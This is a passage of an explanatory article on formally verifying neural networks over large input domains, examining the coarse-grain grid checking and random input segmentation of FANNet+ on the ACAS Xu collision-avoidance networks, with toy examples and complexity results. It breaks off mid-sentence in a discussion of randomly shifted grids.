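# Coarse-grain verification and random input segmentation: checking neural networks over large input domains

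## Background: what it means to check a network over a whole input domain

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove computationally that a trained network behaves acceptably on every input in a stated set, including untested ones. The need is clearest where a network helps steer an aircraft or a robot and a single bad output can cause a collision. The computation required grows quickly with the size of the network and the input set, and much of the research looks for ways to reduce it. *Scaling Model Checking for DNN Analysis via State-Space Reduction and Input Segmentation* (Naseer, Hasan and Shafique, 2023) proposes two for the FANNet+ framework, which uses model checking, an automated search through all states of a formal model for a violation of a stated property. Coarse-grain verification checks the property only at points spaced by a fixed step in each input. Random input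 segmentation holds some inputs at random values and checks the others over their full range. Both methods leave part of the input set unchecked, so the value of finding no violations depends on what is meant by checking a network.

### Networks, domains and properties

A feed-forward network is a function from one list of numbers to another. In the notation of Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, a network with n layers is a composition f = fₙ ∘ … ∘ f₁, and layer i computes

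zᵢ = σᵢ(Wᵢzᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ).

That is, the layer multiplies the previous layer's values by a matrix of weights W, adds a list of biases b, and applies an activation function σ to each result. The hidden layers of the networks discussed here use the ReLU, max(0, x), while the output layer applies only the weights and biases. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) gives an example that is almost as small as possible, f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1), which is zero up to x = −1/2 and then rises in a straight line. Bigger ReLU networks are also continuous and piecewise linear, but in more dimensions, and their slope changes where some neuron switches between zero and a positive value. The weights and biases are fixed after training, so a question about the network's outputs has a definite answer, even if it is hard to find.

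The input domain is the region of inputs over which a requirement must hold, usually a box with a lower and an upper limit for each input. A property has the form "for every x in the domain X, the output f(x) lies in the allowed set Y". A counterexample is an x in X whose output falls outside Y. One counterexample refutes the property, but testing a finite number of inputs cannot prove it on its own, because the box contains infinitely many points.

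Properties of this kind specify only part of what a network should do. Albarghouthi observes that nobody can define cat recognition mathematically, so there is no full definition to check the network against. One can still require a collision-avoidance network to turn the aircraft right when an intruder approaches from the left.

A toy network makes these definitions concrete. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, so the domain is the unit square, and its single output is

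y = 0.1 − |x₁ − 0.35| − |x₂ − 0.6|.

This is a ReLU network because |a| = max(0, a) + max(0, −a). Two hidden neurons compute max(0, x₁ − 0.35) and max(0, 0.35 − x₁), two more do the same for x₂ and 0.6, and the output neuron subtracts the sum of all four from 0.1. The property to check is that y is at most 0 everywhere in the square.

The property is false. The output is positive exactly where |x₁ − 0.35| + |x₂ − 0.6| < 0.1, a diamond centred on (0.35, 0.6) with diagonals of length 0.2. Its area is 0.2 × 0.2 / 2 = 0.02, so the property fails on 2% of the square. This share of the domain's volume is the violation fraction. We can read the diamond off this formula, but we can't do the same for a network with five inputs and hundreds of neurons. The verifier has to work without advance information about whether the property fails, where it fails or on how much of the domain.

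### Testing, falsification and verification

Testing means running the network on chosen inputs and inspecting the outputs. The toy network passes at all four corners of the square and at its centre, where y = −0.15, but we can't infer anything about the diamond from these five results. More tests help but don't remove this difficulty. Certification work on an earlier collision-avoidance system included 1.5 million simulated encounters, and Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, judged this insufficient to show that a continuous network has no faulty behaviour.

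Falsification is a directed search for a counterexample. Typically an optimizer starts from a seed input and moves towards worse outputs. In the toy example, moving from the centre of the square in the direction in which y rises fastest reaches the diamond once each input has changed by 0.075. The search is seldom this easy on trained networks, because their outputs can have many separate peaks and the optimizer may climb the wrong one. Naseer and colleagues point out that failing to find a counterexample this way usually gives no grounds for concluding that none exists.

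Verification aims to reach that conclusion. Albarghouthi divides the techniques into two families. Constraint-based methods turn the network and the property into a system of equations and inequalities and solve it. Abstraction-based methods push a whole set of inputs through the network at once, using approximations that may overstate but never understate the range of possible outputs.

In practice, tools combine searching with proving. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) includes a description of NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University that first runs a fixed number of simulations to look for a counterexample. It computes bounds on the reachable outputs and attempts a proof only if the simulations find none. This order makes sense because simulations can quickly find a large region of violating inputs, while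 a proof takes a lot of computation. Despite its name, coarse-grain verification is closer to testing than to proving.

### A neighbourhood and a large domain

Much of the literature is about small boxes around known inputs. Katz and colleagues call a network δ-locally robust at an input if every other input within δ of it, in each coordinate, receives the same label. They tested one aircraft network at five arbitrary points with five values of δ. Around the first point, Reluplex found an input with a different label at δ = 0.05 and proved that there was none at δ = 0.025.

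The toy network behaves similarly. At (0.3, 0.5) the output is −0.05, which is acceptable, and it remains acceptable for all inputs within 0.025 in each coordinate. Any wider box centred on that point cuts into the diamond. A certificate for the smaller box is valid, but it covers only 0.25% of the square. Certificates around a thousand test inputs would still not cover the inputs between those neighbourhoods.

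FANNet, the predecessor of FANNet+, could only check a network locally, around one seed input at a time with bounded noise added. Safety properties cover a large box of inputs and have no seed input, so Naseer and colleagues introduced their two methods to handle them.

A domain is only large relative to others, however. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that requires a property to hold over the entire bounded state space of a control task. Its proposers say that most existing benchmarks, including the aircraft networks, cover either small neighbourhoods or only part of the state space.

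### SAT, UNSAT and timeout

Verifiers check a property by searching for a counterexample, which is an input in the domain that breaks the required condition. SAT, short for "satisfiable", means that such an input exists and the property is false. UNSAT means that none exists and the property holds. For the toy network, the query is "x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1, and y greater than 0". The answer is SAT, with (0.35, 0.6) as a possible counterexample, since y = 0.1 there. If the property were "y is at most 0.1", the answer would be UNSAT.

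A timeout means that the verifier reached its time limit without an answer, which leaves open whether the property holds. Naseer and colleagues allowed two hours per problem on the aircraft networks, while the 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds. Naseer and colleagues also use a fourth label, NF ("no counterexample found"), when random input segmentation completes all its checks without finding a violation. They do not report this as UNSAT, because holding some inputs at single values leaves parts of the domain unchecked.

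SAT answers are also easier for an outsider to confirm than UNSAT answers, because anyone can run the counterexample through the network and check the output. An UNSAT answer usually comes with no comparable evidence, and competition organizers name machine-checkable UNSAT proofs as a long-term goal. The scoring rules therefore require a tool that reports a violation to supply a valid counterexample when another tool disagrees. A correct answer of either kind earns 10 points, a timeout earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150.

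Rounding errors in computer arithmetic complicate even that check. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that fell outside the stated limits, as long as they were within a small tolerance. As Ladner and colleagues explain, loosening the limits changes the problem and can turn a true UNSAT into a SAT. Since 2026, the input must lie exactly within the domain. If the output meets the violation condition only to within 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result cannot count against another tool's UNSAT.

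### Two guarantees called "sound"

Authors use "sound" for two different guarantees. Liu and colleagues call a solver sound if the property holds whenever the solver returns "holds". Naseer and colleagues call random input segmentation sound because each check examines a subset of the original domain, so a violation found there is also a violation of the original property.

Neither guarantee implies the other. Testing the toy network at the corners and centre of the square can never raise a false alarm, but it can miss violations elsewhere in the square. An abstraction-based verifier can catch every violation and still raise false alarms, because it may overstate the set of possible outputs. If the overstated set lies within the allowed set, the property holds. If it doesn't, the true set may still lie within the allowed set, so the alarm may be false. Katz and colleagues use "sound" to cover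 both guarantees, meaning that their procedure's answer is correct whether it is SAT or UNSAT.

"Complete" also has several meanings. Liu and colleagues require a complete solver never to return "unknown" and to return "violated" only when the violation is real. Katz and colleagues mean that the procedure can always reach one of its two answers. Naseer and colleagues call their method incomplete because it bypasses part of the domain. The practical question is whether a method can settle every case. The developers of PyRAT, a French verifier, call it complete for ReLU networks because it reaches a true or false result given enough time, but in practice it can run out of time.

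These guarantees apply to algorithms, and the programs that implement them can fall short. Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic for speed, and according to its paper, the precautions against rounding error raise confidence but do not guarantee soundness. In the main track of the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues counted answers that were incorrect or lacked a required counterexample. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, had one, the established verifier NeuralSAT had 94, and Agate, an early prototype, had 955. Five of the thirteen tools had none. One of the benchmarks, SoundnessBench, contains planted counterexamples that standard search methods struggle to find, so returning UNSAT on those instances reveals a bug in the tool. Even so, an UNSAT from a mature verifier is strong evidence of a kind that testing cannot provide.

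### The ACAS Xu networks and four of their properties

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It advises one aircraft, the "ownship", on horizontal turns when another, the "intruder", is near. The original design looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. That size was a concern for certified avionics hardware, so the developers explored replacing the table with neural networks. The resulting 45 networks together take up less than 3 megabytes.

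Each network takes five inputs: the distance to the intruder in feet, the angle to the intruder and the intruder's heading (both in radians, relative to the ownship's heading), and the speeds of the ownship and intruder in feet per second. It outputs a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

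Two further quantities determine which network applies: the previous advisory, which has five values, and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, which has nine values from 0 to 100 seconds. For example, network 2_3 applies when the previous advisory is weak left and the time is 5 seconds.

Each of the 45 networks has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons. The first hidden layer has 300 weights and biases, the other five have 2,550 each, and the output layer has 255, for a total of 13,305 parameters. The networks are tiny by current standards but remain a standard test case, with 186 problems in the 2026 competition.

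Katz and colleagues defined ten properties for these networks. Naseer and colleagues ran their two methods on the first four, P1 to P4. In P1 and P2, the intruder is far away and much slower than the ownship. In P3, it is straight ahead and approaching. In P4, it is straight ahead and moving away, but more slowly than the ownship.

| | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (ft) | ≥ 55,947.691 | ≥ 55,947.691 | 1,500 to 1,800 | 1,500 to 1,800 |
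| Angle to intruder (rad) | any | any | −0.06 to 0.06 | −0.06 to 0.06 |
| Intruder's heading (rad) | any | any | ≥ 3.10 | 0 |
| Ownship speed (ft/s) | ≥ 1,145 | ≥ 1,145 | ≥ 980 | ≥ 1,000 |
| Intruder speed (ft/s) | ≤ 60 | ≤ 60 | ≥ 960 | 700 to 800 |
| Required clear-of-conflict score | at most 1,500 | not the highest | not the lowest | not the lowest |

Several of these ranges are open on one side. Property 7 in the same paper, which leaves both angles unrestricted, gives natural limits for them: distances from 0 to 60,760 feet, angles from −π to π, ownship speeds from 100 to 1,200 feet per second and intruder speeds from 0 to 1,200. With those limits, the domain of P1 and P2 takes up about 0.02% of the full input range by volume, and the domain of P3 about one part in 40 million. P4 fixes the intruder's heading at exactly 0, so its domain has only four dimensions. The domains of all four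 properties still contain infinitely many inputs, and none is a neighbourhood of a single known case.

A SAT answer on one of these properties does not necessarily mean the network is faulty. Katz and colleagues tested P2 on 36 networks and found counterexamples in 35. They report that this was later judged acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory. If that advisory was to turn, a network can rank clear of conflict worst even when the intruder is far away.

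## Why checking the whole domain becomes intractable

An ordinary processor can compute one output of an ACAS Xu network, which takes 13,000 multiplications, in microseconds, but may need hours to check a property over a box of inputs. The time depends on the number of neurons, each of which can be on or off, and on the number of inputs, whose values can be combined in many ways. Model checking can add another difficulty, because a tool that lists every state separately may have too many to search.

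### Neurons that are on or off

A ReLU neuron is on when its weighted sum is positive and off when it outputs zero. Once we fix which neurons are on, the network's output is a linear function of its inputs, and a set of linear inequalities describes the inputs that produce this on-off pattern. We can therefore look for a counterexample within one pattern by maximizing a linear function subject to linear constraints. This is a linear program, which computers can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

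The toy network has four hidden neurons, so it has 2⁴ = 16 conceivable patterns. Only four of them cover any area, because x₁ is either above or below 0.35 and x₂ is either above or below 0.6. Where x₁ is above 0.35 and x₂ is below 0.6, the output simplifies to y = x₂ − x₁ − 0.15. The maximum in that region is 0.1, at the corner (0.35, 0.6), so a single linear program can refute the property that y is at most 0. Proving that y is at most 0.1 requires a linear program for each of the four patterns.

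An ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden neurons, so it has 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) conceivable activation patterns. No computer could solve a linear program for each one. A general-purpose solver that treats each ReLU as a choice between two cases may still try to work through them, and Katz and colleagues report that this worst case occurs in practice, which limits the approach to very small networks.

### Why no fast method is known for every network

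A cleverer method might avoid most of the patterns, but probably not on every network. Katz and colleagues stated in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is therefore quick to check, but a polynomial-time method for finding one would also solve a large class of other problems for which nobody knows such a method. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, accepted the result but found and repaired gaps in both halves of the proof.

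One half of the proof is to show that solutions can be checked quickly. Katz and colleagues proposed guessing a counterexample and running it through the network, but they did not rule out that every counterexample might have too many digits to write down in a reasonable time. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which ReLUs are on and which are off, then solve the corresponding linear program. If that program has a solution, it has one with a short description, which resolves the problem of long counterexamples. Their argument also shows that the difficulty comes from the ReLUs, because the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit.

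The other half shows that the problem is hard, by disguising a known hard problem as a question about a network. That problem is 3SAT. It asks whether some choice of true and false for a list of variables satisfies every clause of a formula, where each clause joins three variables or their negations with "or". Sälzer and Lange use this example:

(X₀ or X₁ or X₂) and (not X₀ or X₁ or not X₂) and (not X₁ or X₂ or X₃).

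Each variable becomes a network input between 0 and 1, where 1 means true and 0 means false. In their simplest construction, two hidden neurons per input compute max(0, ½ − xᵢ) and max(0, xᵢ − ½). Their sum is the distance from xᵢ to ½, which reaches its maximum of ½ only when xᵢ is 0 or 1. One more neuron per clause computes max(0, 1 − s), where s is the sum of the clause's three terms, with xᵢ for a plain variable and 1 − xᵢ for a negated one. When every input is 0 or 1, the clause neuron outputs 0 if the clause is satisfied and 1 if it isn't. The network's output y is the sum of the variable neurons minus the sum of the clause neurons.

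With four variables, y is at most 4 × ½ = 2. It equals 2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is satisfied, as with the inputs (0, 1, 0, 1). Changing the last input to 0 violates the third clause and lowers y to 1. The property "y is never 2 in this box" is therefore false exactly when the formula has a solution, so a verifier that was fast on all such networks would also solve 3SAT quickly.

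The original construction by Katz and colleagues used a different pair of neurons, meant to keep each input close to 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange show that this pair allows every value in between, including ½, so the network could have counterexamples that don't match any assignment of true and false.

The repaired proof applies even to very simple networks, such as the one above, which has a single hidden layer, eleven hidden neurons and one output. In a separate construction with more layers, Sälzer and Lange need only three values for all the weights and biases, one negative, one positive and zero. So restricting the architecture or rounding the weights is unlikely to make the problem easy.

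### What the worst case leaves open

NP-completeness describes the hardest networks of each size, including ones built to encode logic puzzles, so it can't be used to estimate how hard a particular trained network is to check. Reluplex works by case splits, in which it assumes that one neuron is on and then that it is off. It proved P1 on 41 of the 45 ACAS Xu networks with about 1.5 million splits in total, or 37,000 per network. P4 needed only about 570 splits per network. Both counts are far below 2³⁰⁰, the number of on/off combinations for a network's 300 neurons.

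Reluplex avoids many splits by keeping a lower and an upper limit for each neuron's weighted sum. If the lower limit is above zero, the neuron is on for all the inputs being considered and needs no split. Each split also tightens the limits of other neurons, and Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the neurons often settled all the rest. On P1, the deepest chain of nested splits averaged 47 of the 300 neurons.

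Even so, checking P1 took an average of 2.7 hours per network, and the checks on the other four networks timed out. The choice of algorithm also makes a large difference. Katz and colleagues tried eight simple queries about two of the networks on several general-purpose solvers, with a four-hour limit. Two well-known solvers, CVC4 and Z3, solved none of them, while Reluplex solved each in 93 seconds or less.

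The size of the domain matters too, even when the network stays the same. In the robustness tests by Katz and colleagues, the time for one of the five inputs rose steeply with δ, the largest permitted change in each coordinate:

| δ | Time to prove (seconds) |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6 |
| 0.025 | 221 |
| 0.05 | 1,331 |
| 0.075 | 4,344 |
| 0.1 | 14,560 |

A box ten times as wide took about 2,400 times as long to check. This is probably because most neurons stay either on or off throughout a small box, which makes the network nearly linear there, while a larger box contains inputs on both sides of many more switching points. A safety property over a large domain is therefore harder to check than a robustness property of the same network. Computing the exact fraction of inputs that violate the property is at least as hard as finding out whether that fraction is above zero.

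### Inputs whose values combine

Trying k values for each of d inputs makes kᵈ combinations. With 100 values per input, the toy network, which has two inputs, has 10,000 combinations, and an ACAS Xu network, which has five, has 10 billion. Checking those 10 billion at a million evaluations per second would take just under three hours. With 1,000 values per input, the ACAS Xu network would have 10¹⁵ combinations, which would take about 32 years. Five inputs is few compared with the 784 pixels of a 28-by-28 black-and-white image, for which two values per pixel already make about 10²³⁶ combinations.

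None of these tests covers the points in between. An exact method has to cover them, which it can do by enumerating the regions on which the network is linear. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) describes how to do this one layer at a time. Each neuron in the first hidden layer switches along a flat boundary, a line if there are two inputs, and these boundaries cut the input space into regions. Within each region, the next layer's neurons also switch along flat boundaries, which cut the region into smaller ones. After the last hidden layer, the network is linear on every remaining region, and solving a linear program for each region and each output condition determines whether the property holds.

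The number of regions depends heavily on the number of inputs. The first hidden layer of an ACAS Xu network has 50 neurons and so 2⁵⁰ conceivable on-off patterns, about 10¹⁵. But 50 flat boundaries can cut a five-dimensional input space into at most 2,369,936 regions, so nearly all of those patterns are impossible. For a whole network with d inputs, ℓ layers including the output layer, and at most n neurons per hidden layer, Froese and colleagues give an upper bound that grows as n^((ℓ−1)d). Ignoring constant factors, this is 50³⁰ for ACAS Xu, or about 10⁵¹, which is far below 2³⁰⁰ but still too many to enumerate.

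A problem is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of inputs, d, if it can be solved by an algorithm in which d contributes only a separate factor to the running time, such as 2ᵈ × n³. With five inputs, that factor would be 32, however wide the network. Some questions about ReLU networks are fixed-parameter tractable in this sense, such as whether a network with one hidden layer ever gives two different inputs the same output.

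Froese and colleagues prove that verification almost certainly doesn't. They start from another hard problem, multicoloured clique, which is to choose one node of each colour from a graph with k colours so that every two chosen nodes are connected. They build a network with one hidden layer and only k inputs, where each input's value represents the node chosen for one colour. They number the nodes so that every pair has a different sum. If the nodes of one colour are 1 and 2 and those of another are 4 and 8, the possible sums are 5, 6, 9 and 10, so the sum of two inputs identifies the pair of nodes. The network's maximum output is k + k(k − 1)/2 if such a choice exists, with one point per colour and one per pair of colours, and at least 1 lower if it doesn't. With three colours, the verifier has to distinguish a maximum of 6 from a maximum of 5 or less.

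The network has only as many inputs as the graph has colours, so a verifier that handled low-dimensional inputs efficiently would also find small cliques efficiently. That would contradict the exponential time hypothesis, the widely used assumption that solving 3SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables in the worst case. Under this assumption, and for a fixed number of layers, the exponent of n has to grow in proportion to d. Plain enumeration is close to the best possible, since a better algorithm might halve the exponent but could not stop this growth. Approximating the maximum output to within any constant factor is just as hard by this measure.

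Verification can also be hard for networks with few inputs. The exponent (ℓ − 1)d grows with the number of layers, ℓ, and Froese and colleagues show that verification is NP-hard even for single-input networks if the number of layers is unlimited.

*Parameterized Complexity of $L_p$-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* (Das, Froese and colleagues, August 2026) extends the hardness to a much more restricted type of network, with one hidden layer and no negative weights after it. The output is then a convex function of the inputs, so finding its minimum takes only polynomial time. But for the Euclidean distance and many others, computing the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of a change in output to the change in input that causes it, is hard in the same way as verification. Here too, enumeration is essentially optimal under the exponential time hypothesis. Approximation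 is easier. For any fixed relative error, there are algorithms in which the dimension contributes only a separate factor to the running time.

These are all worst-case results about how the required computation grows. They make it unlikely that a general method will remove the dependence on the number of inputs, but a given network with five inputs need not be hard to verify, and Reluplex's results on P4 show that some are not.

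### States in a model checker

Model checking suits systems that change over time, such as communication protocols and hardware controllers. A feed-forward network turns an input into an output and stops, so anyone who model-checks one must first decide what counts as a state.

The usual formal model is a Kripke structure, which consists of states, one or more initial states, the permitted transitions between states, and labels that list which basic statements are true in each state. The model checker follows paths from the initial states and looks for one that breaks the property. A state explosion occurs if the number of states grows too large to search.

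Naseer, Minhas and colleagues (2019), in *FANNet*, used this approach to measure how much noise a network tolerates. They changed each value of a seed input by a whole-number percentage and checked whether this could change the network's classification. If it could, they reduced the permitted noise and tried again. On a small network that distinguishes two types of leukaemia, they found no misclassification with noise of up to 11% in either direction.

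FANNet's Kripke structure has an initial state and one state for every combination of noise values and output class. With C classes and m noise values for each of n noisy inputs, there are 1 + mⁿC states. Every state can lead to every state except the initial one, so there are mⁿC(1 + mⁿC) transitions. The simplest example has two classes and two inputs, each of which either stays the same or increases by 1, so it has 1 + 2² × 2 = 9 states and 72 transitions. The hidden neurons don't appear as states because passing through them changes none of the labels.

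Naseer (2024), in *Establishing Formal Behavioral Guarantees for Trained Neural Networks*, gives figures for a heart disease classifier with two classes, 622 weights and biases, and noise on four of its inputs:

| Noise range | Values per input | Noise combinations | States | Transitions (approx.) | Average time with FANNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±1% | 3 | 3⁴ = 81 | 163 | 26,000 | 430 s |
| ±2% | 5 | 5⁴ = 625 | 1,251 | 1.6 million | 13,770 s |
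| ±10% | 21 | 21⁴ = 194,481 | 388,963 | 150 billion | 87,800 s |

The time rises from about seven minutes to almost four hours and then to a full day. It doesn't rise in proportion to the number of states, which grows by a factor of 311 between the last two rows while the time grows by a factor of 6. But the number of states is already large for a single seed input with modest noise. That number follows from the way FANNet models a network, so changing the model checker would not reduce it. In *A Formal Approach to Identifying the Impact of Noise on Neural Networks*, Bhatti, Naseer and colleagues (2022) describe the framework as independent of the model checker and run it with Storm, which computes probabilities, instead of the original nuXmv.

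Listing the noise values also limits the check to whole-number percentages, a finite set that plain testing can cover too. Running the heart disease network on all 194,481 combinations takes roughly 120 million multiplications, which a modern processor can do in less than a second. On the leukaemia network, Naseer and colleagues themselves found that exhaustive testing in MATLAB took less time than FANNet, although the time and memory needed for testing grew faster as the noise range widened.

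Extending this structure from noise around one input to a whole domain means covering all kᵈ combinations of input values. With 100 values for each of the five ACAS Xu inputs and two outcomes, property satisfied or property violated, the structure would have 20 billion states.

### Representing noise symbolically

FANNet+ represents the noise as a variable in a formula that the model checker reasons about, instead of giving each noise value its own state. All states with the same output class then merge into one. Naseer and colleagues state this merging rule as a conjecture, but it is easy to justify for this structure because every state has the same possible successors, so two states with the same label are interchangeable. The merged model has an initial state and one state per class, so a classifier with two classes needs three states and six transitions, however wide the noise range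 is. Networks with more classes also need only three states if the model records only whether the output is correct.

FANNet+ moves the limits on the noise into the property. The model checker then has to show that either the output is always correct or the noise exceeds its limits at some point. A counterexample is a noise value within the limits that causes a misclassification.

The model is much smaller, but checking it still means determining whether any permitted noise changes the output, which is the same NP-complete problem about ReLUs. A solver that handles the network's arithmetic replaces the search through listed states. It can rule out a whole range of noise values with one argument instead of checking each value.

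Naseer reports that FANNet+ took between 3.4 and 15 seconds on the heart disease network for the same three noise ranges. Even if the widest range took the full 15 seconds, FANNet+ was more than 5,800 times as fast as FANNet on that range.

The reported speed-up of up to 8,000 times also comes from state-space reduction. Naseer and colleagues measured it by running FANNet and FANNet+ on the leukaemia and heart disease networks with the same seed inputs and noise limits, and without coarse-grain verification or random input segmentation. The abstract of the FANNet+ paper leaves this unclear because it gives the figure right after introducing both state-space reduction and input segmentation. The speed-up is also measured only against FANNet, a slow baseline, so it doesn't show how FANNet+ compares with dedicated verifiers such as Reluplex.

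### Why the symbolic model does not solve the problem of large domains

Naseer and colleagues write that treating the inputs in the same way as the noise does not help with large domains for a system as non-linear as a neural network. The five ACAS Xu inputs would become variables, and the limits of the domain would go into the property. This shrinks the Kripke structure to only a few states, but the added input bounds may make the property too large for the model checker to verify.

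The extra reasoning the solver must do is a more plausible cause of the intractability than the length of the input bounds. Five inputs with a lower and an upper limit each need only ten inequalities, hardly more than the noise limits on four inputs. But an ACAS Xu network has about 21 times as many weights and biases as the heart disease network, so the solver has many more neurons to resolve as on or off. A large domain also leaves more neurons undecided than noise of a few per cent around a seed input, which fixes many of them on or off. The times Katz and colleagues measured for robustness checks on growing boxes are consistent with this explanation, although they come from a different solver.

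If the domain makes the formula too hard to solve, one remedy is to give the solver only part of the domain at a time. Many dedicated verifiers split the domain into smaller boxes and check every one. Naseer and colleagues instead check only selected points or slices.

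## Coarse-grain verification: checking points on a regular grid

Coarse-grain verification replaces the input domain with a finite list of points. The user chooses a separate step for each input, because the inputs may have different units, such as feet and radians. The values to try for each input start at its lower limit and increase by its step, and the grid contains every combination of these values. The method checks the property at each grid point in turn. If it finds a violation, it stops and returns SAT, with that point as the counterexample. If every point passes, the property remains unproved.

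### How the number of points grows

An input that ranges from l to u with step s takes n = ⌊(u − l)/s⌋ + 1 values, where the brackets mean rounding down. The number of grid points is the product of these counts over all d inputs:

N = n₁ × n₂ × … × n_d.

A step longer than the range gives n = 1, so the method tries that input only at its lower limit.

Halving a step adds a new value between every two neighbours, so the number of values nearly doubles each time, from 5 to 9, then 17, then 33. Halving all the steps therefore multiplies the work by almost 2ᵈ, which is 4 for the toy network and 32 for an ACAS Xu network.

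Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, used a grid on collision-avoidance networks that they trained themselves, with the same five inputs as ACAS Xu. The grid has 32 distances, 41 values for each of the two angles and 4 for each of the two speeds, which makes 32 × 41 × 41 × 4 × 4 = 860,672 points. Running a network with five hidden layers of 50 neurons on all of these points took 0.384 seconds on a single processor core. Adding a value between every two neighbouring values of every input would make about 20 million points, which would take about 9 seconds at the same speed. Doing so again would make about 548 million points, which would take about 4 minutes.

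According to *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022), running a network on every grid point can work only if the network has few inputs, as networks in control systems often do.

### Choosing the step

Naseer and colleagues recommend a finer grid when the network, the input domain or the available computing resources are larger, but they give no formula for the step. More computing resources make a finer grid practical. The advice about network size also has some logic, since a larger network's output can bend in more places, which leaves room for smaller violating regions, although each evaluation also takes more computation.

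Whether a grid will find a violating region depends on the region's width, which none of these quantities measures. Two networks of the same size, checked over the same domain, may need very different grid steps. Naseer and colleagues consider the method efficient when a property fails over a large part of the domain, but warn that it may miss rare violations. The method found no violations on the ACAS Xu networks.

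### What a model checker adds

At a grid point every input has a fixed value, so each neuron is either on or off, and running the network once shows whether the property holds there. This check doesn't need a model checker, but the code repository for FANNet+, *Optimized SMT-based model checking for trained DNN analysis*, lists the model checker nuXmv among its requirements and has scripts for both coarse-grain analysis and random input segmentation.

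Naseer and colleagues compared FANNet with MATLAB on the leukaemia network and concluded that model checking scales better than testing. That result has little bearing on a grid of fixed points, because FANNet was searching a range of noise values and a check at one grid point leaves nothing to search. The MATLAB program's memory use also grew so quickly partly because it built a matrix of all noise combinations before it started. A program that generates one point at a time needs very little memory.

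A model checker that calculates with exact fractions could still help with rounding errors, but its answer might not match what an aircraft does, because the aircraft would run the network in floating-point arithmetic. Jia and Rinard instead recommend evaluating the grid points on the software that will be deployed, or on an accurate simulation of it. They also round every input to the nearest grid point when the network is in use, so enumerating the grid points amounts to a proof.

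A solver might also rule out many grid points with a single argument, for example by bounding the output over a whole box. But that argument would cover the points in between too, making the grid unnecessary. The main benefit of using nuXmv here is probably convenience, since FANNet+ can use the same formal model for both its methods.

### What fits between the points

With a step of 0.25, each input of the toy network takes five values, so the grid has 25 points. The diamond where the property fails lies entirely inside one cell of this grid. The outputs at the cell's corners are:

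| | x₁ = 0.25 | x₁ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| x₂ = 0.75 | −0.15 | −0.2 |
| x₂ = 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.15 |

The grid point nearest the diamond is (0.25, 0.5), where y = −0.1. All 25 points satisfy the property, although it fails on 2% of the square.

Halving the step gives 81 points, and only one of them, (0.375, 0.625), violates the property, with y = 0.05. If the method goes through the values of x₁ in order and tries every x₂ for each, this is the 33rd point it checks.

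Checking a finer grid can still miss a violation that a coarser grid includes. A step of 1/3 gives 16 points, and one of them, (1/3, 2/3), is a violation with y at about 0.017 that the 25-point grid misses. Halving the step avoids this problem because the new grid keeps all the old points, including any counterexamples.

Coarse-grain verification also doesn't take into account how close each point comes to a violation. The output at (0.25, 0.5) is the highest of the 25, and an optimizer started there would enter the diamond after raising both inputs by slightly more than 0.05. Running an optimizer from the worst few grid points would take little computation.

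Any box in the domain whose sides are at least as long as the grid steps contains a grid point. If all the grid points pass, the property therefore holds at one or more points in every such box. The largest axis-parallel square that fits inside the diamond has sides of length 0.1, so any grid with a step below 0.1 has a point in the diamond, wherever the diamond lies in the domain.

But a region can have a large volume without containing such a box. Suppose we remove x₂ from the toy network, leaving

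y = 0.1 − |x₁ − 0.35|.

The property now fails on a strip from x₁ = 0.25 to x₁ = 0.45 that runs the full height of the square and covers 20% of it. All 25 points pass again, because the grid has only five values of x₁ and none is inside the strip. (At x₁ = 0.25 the output is exactly 0, which is allowed.) With five input variables and the same step, the grid has 3,125 points but still only five values of x₁, so it still misses the strip, which again covers 20% of the domain.

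The claim that the method suits properties violated over large regions therefore holds only if those regions are also wide in every direction. Strips can arise whenever a violation depends mainly on one input, and they can also be diagonal. If a property fails wherever x₁ − x₂ is between 0.01 and 0.24, it fails on about 20% of the square, but the grid misses the whole region because x₁ − x₂ is a multiple of 0.25 at every grid point.

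Other arrangements of the same number of points leave smaller gaps. Ullrich and Vybíral (2017), in *An upper bound on the minimal dispersion*, study the largest axis-parallel box that contains none of n given points. For the best arrangements, its volume shrinks in proportion to 1/n in any number of dimensions. On a regular grid, the largest empty box lies between two neighbouring values of one input and spans the full range of all the others, so halving its volume means halving the step. With five inputs, that takes about 32 times as many points if all the steps shrink together, while the best arrangements need only about twice as many.

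### Fixed and randomly shifted grids

The grid points are fixed rather than chosen at random, so finding no violations at them does not support any probability statement about the network, such as an estimate of the violation fraction with a known margin of error. All 25 points can pass whether the property fails on 2% of the square, on 20%, or everywhere except very close to those points.

Environmental scientists face a similar problem when they drill for buried contamination. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2002), a grid is a probability-based sampling design only if its first point is random. To apply this to a network, we draw a random offset between zero and one step for each input and shift the whole grid by these offsets. In the toy example, this leaves 4 × 4 = 16 points in the square.

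We can now calculate the probability of hitting a given region. If the region is no longer than one step in any input, at most one grid point can fall inside it, and

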